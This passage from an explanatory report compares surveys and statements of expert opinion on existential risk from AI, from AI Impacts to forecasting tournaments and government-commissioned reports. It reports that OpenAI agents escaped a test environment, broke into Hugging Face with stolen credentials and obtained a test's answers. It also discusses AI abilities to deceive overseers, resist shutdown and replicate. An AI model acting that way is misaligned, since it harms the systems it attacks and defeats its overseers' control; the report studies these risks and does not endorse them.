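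However, all four wordings invited an answer in per cent. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues asked some college graduates to give the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". They also showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in per cent. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, their 5% would become about 1 in 20 million.

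AI Impacts doubts that they would. It knows of only one study that has found the effect, and it argues that a respondent with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. It also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI, and have probably met such comparisons before, gave slightly higher numbers than the rest. These are good arguments, but AI Impacts could settle the matter by giving the lightning example to a random group of AI researchers. Until someone does, Joshua Blake's view has some merit. In an online comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), he guessed that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and he treated the figure as an upper limit on what the median researcher believes.

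AI Impacts largely shares its critics' doubts about whether AI researchers can forecast such things at all. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists often predict their own fields badly. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked only for "current best guesses". Researchers' forecasts can also change quickly. Their predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but by thirteen years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

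That shift is a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk, although it concerned the speed of progress, and people can misjudge how fast a technology will develop without being wrong about its dangers. Grace makes a more modest case for publishing the number, which is that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows they were wrong.

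### The researchers who did not answer

Because 15,681 of the people invited, or 85%, did not reply, the survey by itself provides very little information about the whole group. A median of 5% implies only that at least half of the 2,778 respondents, or 1,389 people, gave an answer of 5% or more.

- If no non-respondent would have given 5% or more, the share among everyone who received the invitation is 1,389 ÷ 18,459, or 7.5%.
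- If all of them would have, the share is (1,389 + 15,681) ÷ 18,459, or 92.5%.

A pseudonymous critic in the online discussion of Grace's post noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% because low rates leave so much room for bias. AI Impacts answers that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%, and that the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. Grace added that an earlier offer of $100 had not raised the rate. A 15% response rate is therefore normal for such a survey, but the results can still be heavily biased.

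The survey invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have accepted or refused it because of their views on extinction, unless they recognised AI Impacts or followed its links to earlier surveys. About 15% of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, and they could have seen only its first three pages. Of those who answered something, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions.

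Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2019, when respondents were less cited and more often academics. The underrepresented groups mostly gave similar answers to everyone else, so these gaps do little to distort the result. Academics and industry researchers had the same median of 5%. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as among all respondents. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field. People in Asia were also less likely to respond,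 but those who had studied there gave a higher median of 10%, so more responses from Asia would have raised the overall figure.

The most persuasive test uses respondents' interest in the subject. If worried researchers had been especially likely to respond and had raised the median, removing them should lower it. AI Impacts looked only at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median on the extinction questions was also 5%.

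This makes it hard to attribute the result to a committed minority, but it also means that people who had hardly considered the question gave the same number as everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended the survey in the online discussion, considered this a much bigger complication than the response rate. In his view, typical machine-learning researchers have not thought very seriously about the impacts of AI, and their answers show an intuition that various bad outcomes are plausible. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. It is unclear how far they differed from other respondents on the overall-impact question. In one table in the journal article, 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in another, what appears to be the same group has a median of 5%.

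Christiano also tried to estimate how large the remaining bias could be. The biggest differences in response rate between demographic groups were around 1.5 to 1, and he thought it implausible that opinions about risk, which the invitation did not mention, could produce a difference of 3 to 1. These ratios allow more useful estimates than the bounds alone. If researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance are *k* times as likely to respond as the others, and they make up half of the respondents, then their true share is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). The last column below applies the same correction to the 57.8% of respondents who actually gave at least 5%.

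| How much likelier concerned researchers were to respond | True share, if half of respondents gave at least 5% | True share, if 57.8% did |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 48% |
| 2 times | 33% | 41% |
| 3 times | 25% | 31% |

A fairly modest bias would be enough to turn the majority into a minority, but the bias could also run the other way. If concerned researchers were 1.5 times less likely to respond, the 50% would become 60%. Even a bias that Christiano thought implausibly large would leave at least a quarter of the field giving existential catastrophe a 5% chance in 2023, so critics can reasonably doubt that most AI researchers held this view, but they can't reasonably call it fringe.

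The "field" here means researchers who published at six technical venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, including the one on fairness, accountability and transparency. The academics who publish at those conferences are the ones Deepak P. accused governments of ignoring. A higher response rate would not have included them, because AI Impacts invited only researchers from the six venues it had chosen.

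## Surveys that ask other questions or other experts

AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading technical venues to estimate the probability of extinction. Other researchers have asked AI specialists what worries them, which arguments they accept or how likely lesser disasters are. Some have asked different groups about the probability of extinction. Median estimates for the worst outcomes range from well under 1% to 25%. Much of that range comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked to estimate.

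### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers to date. They listed 165,226 authors who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing to an online repository since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. Unlike AI Impacts, they offered no payment. Their response rate of 7.6% includes people who started the questionnaire but didn't finish it. They analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, about 4.3% of the number invited. About three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They came from at least 92 countries, but the questionnaire was available only in English.

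Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried sorting the answers with software, but found the results unhelpful and read the answers instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then reduced these to 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three of them.

Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people. Karanam, who did most of the coding, says that share was about the same in universities and in industry.

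The survey has 51 categories, so almost every worry looks like a minority concern. Bias, which critics say governments neglect in favour of extinction risk, reached only 4.5%, and privacy 4.0%. Anyone who cites the survey to call existential risk a fringe worry would have to say the same of bias and privacy.

The 3.4% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One answer under disempowerment predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable, which is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. Adding these four categories to the 3.4% gives 12%. That is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into several categories and many people who worry about control have smaller failures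 in mind.

Combining categories also raises the totals for the other worries. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam notes that few of these respondents described a specific use, so some may have been thinking of engineered pandemics and others of students cheating. However the categories are combined, most researchers named something other than the loss of humanity's future.

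Respondents were also fairly positive about AI in general. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw the two as about equal. Another 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the questionnaire did not define, was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

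O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative of the field. Tech Brew points out that the survey is also limited because it predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

The team recommends that policymakers and researchers work on risks that are already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This advice goes further than the team's evidence, because the open question was only about people's greatest worry, not what they want governments to do.

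### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

The UCL survey's 3% is a share of people, while the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so the same group of researchers could produce both figures.

| Number of researchers | Chance of existential catastrophe they give | What worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Misinformation |
| 30 | 5% | Malicious use |
| 27 | 10% | Loss of jobs |
| 3 | 50% | Existential risk |

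The researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or something as bad is 5%, but only three name existential risk as their greatest worry. The 27 who worry about jobs put the probability at twice the median, but a poll about worries would not show this.

The results of the two real surveys are fairly similar where they overlap. AI Impacts' respondents were also more concerned about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals.

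A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Researchers who took that number literally and ranked their worries by expected harm would be unlikely to put misinformation first. Either most people don't rank their worries this way, or many of those who write "5%" mean something vaguer than one chance in twenty. Both are probably true to some extent, but only the second would weaken the AI Impacts figure.

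### Whether doubters know the arguments

Some surveys instead ask researchers whether they agree with particular statements. In an early example from 2022, 36% of the specialists surveyed in language processing, the field behind chatbots, thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war", IFLScience reports. Some respondents objected to the comparison and wrote that they would have agreed with less extreme wording, so the survey's organisers considered 36% an underestimate of serious concern. However, people can call an outcome plausible and still give it only a 1% chance, and humanity might recover from a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war.

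To find out why experts differ, Field asked them whether they agreed with various statements. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about one in ten answered. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. They may think that the public debate exaggerates a danger that still deserves some attention.

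The answers fell into two loose clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, expecting that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. In the whole sample, 51% expected such a drive, 37% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, 35% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and 42% considered AGI too far away to be worth worrying about.

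Field suspects that many doubters have not encountered the arguments. One of these concerns "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. In his sample, 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it. Field says 21% had heard of it, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought an off switch would always work, compared with 41% of the others.

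This explanation covers only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. The square of that is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Field also tested more directly whether doubt comes mainly from ignorance of the arguments, by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. One was a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and another was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, reading the arguments should have had more effect. But five minutes of reading is not much, and only 87 people continued past this part of the questionnaire.

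### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, has compared specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters spent several months making forecasts, debating them in teams and revising them. The tournament offered rewards for accuracy and well-argued reasons, and it demanded much more of participants than a 15-minute questionnaire.

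In a summary written with the Institute, Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI. "Extinction" here includes any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and a "catastrophe" is one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Forecast for AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts put the chance of extinction at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Both figures exclude permanent disempowerment, which the 5% from AI Impacts includes, so the experts were not necessarily less worried than ordinary AI researchers.

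The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed partly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. After the tournament, the Institute asked many of the participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement must have had other causes.

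In the written arguments, sceptics said that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Others replied that an AI system might act first to stop people from shutting it down, that it could use engineered diseases or weapons not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Three years of results can't settle a question about 2100, but they give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts, even though superforecasters are known for their skill at prediction.

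The AI experts were also an unusual sample. Only 29 of them estimated the probability of extinction. Of all the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes existential risk seriously, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect their social circles rather than their knowledge of AI.

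People can consider a risk unlikely and still prioritize it. The Institute asked both groups how they would divide extra money and researchers among efforts to prevent different existential risks, and both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity this century. Both groups chose only among existential risks, so their answers don't show whether they would put extinction from AI ahead of fraud or discrimination.

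In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, the gap shows how far apart informed people can be, not how opinion divides in the profession.

### Catastrophes short of extinction

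More recent surveys have mostly asked about lesser catastrophes, where the answer depends heavily on the threshold used. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

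The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies made no extra effort. The highest average, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons development and the ability of AI systems to spread themselves. A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so it could fall far short of human extinction. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, and a million people are about 0.01% of the world's population.

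Saeri and colleagues also let every expert choose three top concerns from the whole list. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Instead, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the concentration of power and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity. The rankings may differ partly because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but one would also expect a difference if people do not rank their worries by expected harm.

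The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher threshold when it surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, company leaders, economists and other specialists between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depends heavily on how fast the technology advances.

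| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts estimated a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, without assuming either scenario. The newer figures are lower, even for rapid progress. The difference is weak evidence that experts became less worried, because the 2026 panel includes many people from outside AI research and the tournament had only 30 AI experts. It does count against the idea that four years of fast progress caused general panic among specialists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panel members had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine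 months. If they also came to think the rapid scenario more likely, their overall risk estimates should have moved towards the figures for that scenario.

A forecaster can expect an AI disaster and still think extinction is very unlikely. The panel's superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the general public. In 2022, superforecasters differed from AI experts mainly over the most extreme outcomes.

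### Support for regulation

Few of these surveys show what researchers want governments to do about existential risk. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. People might want regulation because they fear extinction or because they are concerned about privacy, so critics and campaigners can both cite this result as support.

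O'Donovan and colleagues describe two other surveys with similar results. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. However, 76% also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so some may have preferred not to pursue it directly because they expected the attempt to fail.

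For most of the 24 risks, experts in the Delphi study rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible, along with the developers of general-purpose AI. They also thought affordable precautions would roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, to 9%. They therefore supported official action on a risk closely tied to extinction, but gave governments much the same responsibility for fraud and discrimination.

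### Safety leaders and the selection effect

The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked participants for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median answer among AI researchers in general, according to AI Impacts.

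Respondents meant different things by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which this respondent thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. Some of the 25% therefore refers to outcomes that these respondents would not call catastrophes.

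People who already fear that AI will end humanity are more likely to go into safety work, which can make the median risk estimate in the safety field much higher than the median among all researchers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 100 put it at 25%. If 2% of the first group and 30% of the second go into safety work, the safety field will have 18 people who say 5% and 30 who say 25%. Without anyone changing their mind, the field's median will be 25%, although the median among all 1,000 researchers is 5%.

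The summit's organisers chose whom to invite, which narrowed the sample further. Some people who work on AI safety complained that the guest list favoured one circle within their field. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already believed these risks deserved dedicated work.

Selection doesn't prove the safety leaders wrong. Climate scientists are also more worried about climate change than the average physicist. But a survey can't show how much of the safety leaders' worry comes from what they have learned and how much from what drew them to the subject. The 25% figure is good evidence of their own views but very poor evidence of mainstream opinion.

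Being interested enough to attend a talk may have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience's self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers also changed the wording and replaced free numerical answers with ranges.

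### The surveys compared

The broad surveys of AI researchers all predate the events of mid-2026. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished answering on 10 June 2026, two days before the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Researchers have not necessarily become more worried since. A smaller share of AI Impacts' respondents gave high estimates of an extremely bad outcome in 2023 than in 2022, even though they expected powerful AI sooner.

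| Group | Date | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing researchers | 2022 | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war this century? | — | 36% agreed |
| AI experts in the forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 29 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 88 | Median 0.38% |
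| Authors at six AI venues, surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | Median 5% |
| Authors of AI papers, UCL survey | June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3,718 | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI professionals, surveyed by Field | Published 2025 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 111 | 77% agreed |
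| AI experts, surveyed by Pew | Published 2025 | Views on AI's effects and regulation | 1,013 | More optimistic than the public, but also wanted more regulation |
| Experts in the Delphi study | Late 2025 | Chance that dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | Part of a panel of 272 | Mean 21.5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | Median 25% |
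| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | May–June 2026 | Chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | — | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

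## Which experts governments heard

When Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen raised the prospect of human extinction in 2023, they read out a sentence signed by a few hundred experts and public figures rather than quoting a survey of researchers. Three years later, Andy Burnham relied on a letter from the directors of his own government's institute. Expert opinion mostly reaches governments through open letters, advisers, company chiefs and scientific reports that governments commission. In each case, somebody picks the experts or they put themselves forward, so ministers may hear views that differ a good deal from those of the typical researcher.

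### Three open letters

The sentence that Sunak and von der Leyen read out is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center, a research and campaign group in San Francisco, explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who took those risks seriously, without claiming that they were a majority.

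More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk at its launch, including executives from Microsoft and Google but not from Meta. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk by campaigners for a halt to superintelligence, notes that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Such names impress ministers, but in the AI Impacts survey highly cited researchers as a group were no more worried than others.

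Hinton's estimates show how an expert may adjust a number for a government audience. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that, if advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. Hinton has explained that his lower figures make allowance for colleagues who are less worried, so ministers who hear 10% are hearing his guess at a reasonable compromise between their views and his own.

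The next large statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, went much further. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. The statement's website at one stage showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, has since listed 134,015. Most signatories can't be AI researchers, and their demand for a scientific consensus implies that none yet exists.

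On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published the third letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development.

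| Statement | Who could sign | Signatures | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Experts and public figures | More than 350 at launch | Reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Anyone | 134,015 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | Roughly 1,400 by September | American help in building the means to slow AI development |

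The July signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Few of them were asking for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their reasons for signing also varied. In comments published with the letter, an OpenAI researcher described a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, while an Anthropic employee valued American leadership of the effort for the sake of "the liberties of the free world". The letter does not mention extinction.

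### Why signatures cannot be turned into percentages

Working out what share of a field agrees with a letter requires knowing how many people could have signed it and what those who didn't sign think. The University College London team listed 165,226 authors of AI papers. If all 1,400 July signatories were on that list, they would make up 0.8% of it. But most of the other authors could not have signed because they did not work for a frontier company.

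If the letter instead reached 7,000 eligible employees, the signatories would be 20% of them, but the share who agreed could be anything from 20% to nearly 100%. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, worried about a manager's reaction or never opened the message. A survey with a 15% response rate has a similar problem, but its respondents can answer "no", while a letter records only agreement.

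Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the July letter showed "such strong consensus" across rival companies. Senior people at several of them did agree, which is unusual and matters to a government judging whether companies would cooperate, but the letter did not show what most of their colleagues thought.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years in AI research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote in a post that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Next Web reported that the post had passed 150 million views.

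According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, who had defended the AI Impacts survey, wrote that building superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean losing control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happened.

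Christiano is a clear example of how safety researchers' opinions reached the US government. He had been head of safety at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in the week of these warnings he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. His warning applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with inadequate safeguards, and it does not give a probability of extinction. People who quote it beside Hubinger's 10% tend to leave out that condition.

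These researchers were selected, much like the safety leaders surveyed in February, and Marks's remark about senior staff is one employee's impression of one industry. But they see the newest models before anyone else, and the July break-in had given them new evidence. Governments have good reason to hear them, as long as nobody treats their views as representative of the profession.

It is also unclear what Hubinger's 10% means. Axios notes that inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as if Boeing's head of safety had told them, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft had a 10% chance of catastrophe. Congress mostly reacted with the alarm that passengers would feel.

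### Irving's even odds

On 3 October, Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote in TIME that there was "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). This was the highest figure from anyone who had recently held a senior government post. Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute. By the time of the essay he had moved to an organisation called Resolution, so he was not speaking for the government.

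Irving said he chose something like a coin flip, without claiming precision, because basic disputes about AI remain unresolved. He thinks they will stay that way until it is too late to change course, and he concluded that development should pause now. A summary of the essay, *Media Monitor* (2026), lists four skills that he thinks an AI system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination among many agents. He considers these very close to what AI companies deliberately train for.

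That argument explains how an AI system might become able to kill everyone. It gives less reason to choose 50% over 5%, because unresolved disputes justify a wide range of estimates rather than any particular one. Irving's figure is ten times the median in the AI Impacts survey and twice the median among the safety leaders who met in February 2026, even though both groups also counted permanent disempowerment.

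Irving's former post supports the critics' suspicion that the British government listened to very worried people. But the Institute's published work does not reflect anything like his estimate, and neither does its directors' November letter to Burnham, which was about weakening oversight.

### Why the sceptics disagree

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejected the September warnings. He regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but, The Next Web reports, said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. The sceptics in the 2022 forecasting tournament had made a similar point about the difficulty of reaching everyone. Marcus still supports regulation, and at a Senate hearing with Sam Altman in May 2023 he asked for a new agency to oversee AI. A government that followed his advice would regulate AI more strictly than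 Britain does, without mentioning extinction.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He has two main reasons. He thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and a real ability to reason and plan. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He says that people want power because evolution made them social animals, and that engineers can give machines other goals and build in limits, improving the designs step by step as they did with jet engines.

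The first reason is much less convincing now. Nolan reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face found an unknown software flaw, got onto the open internet and combined stolen credentials with further exploits, which takes a good deal of planning. The second reason is harder to dismiss, but the agents in that July incident broke into another company to get the answers to a test, which did not require a lust for power. LeCun would presumably reply that this was bad engineering that better engineers can fix.

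Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not belittle AI. They object to treating AI as "a separate species", an autonomous and potentially superintelligent being. They base their case on the difference between what a system can do in a laboratory and what it does in the world. Hospitals, banks and armies take years to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are costly, and they can require a system to prove itself on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, an AI system becomes dangerous when people give it power, and people have many ways to withhold that power, such as audits, restricted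 permissions and automatic cut-offs.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient. They think trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers could do harm by concentrating power and leaving everyone dependent on those developers' safeguards. In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events to calculate them from and no accepted theory to derive them from.

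The Hugging Face attack can be read as evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents were in a test environment and had no permission to do what they did, so withholding power from them failed. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, and this is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. They might also expect to persuade few of their opponents. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say it is hard to find a middle ground between their outlook and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

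Governments did hear from sceptics. LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee concluded a few months later that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely than near-term ones but did not rule them out.

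### The commissioned reports

Governments heard from the broadest range of experts through the regular scientific assessment of AI requested at Bletchley Park. More than 30 people wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), and over 100 experts contributed. Governments and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report names 32 nominating bodies, including China, India, Kenya, the EU and the UN, but not the United States. The panel could only comment on the science. The writers decided what to include, and Bengio, as chair, had final responsibility. Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat, although the writers were independent of the governments that backed them.

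Bengio and colleagues speak of loss of control only where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Three things would have to coincide:

- The systems would need the necessary abilities, such as deceiving their overseers, making long-term plans and resisting shutdown.
- They would need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, because somebody had told them to or because their goals conflicted with people's intentions.
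- People would have to deploy them where they could do damage, for example with access to energy grids or cloud computing.

The February report found early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratory tests, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. AI agents still lost track of long tasks, for example, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves.

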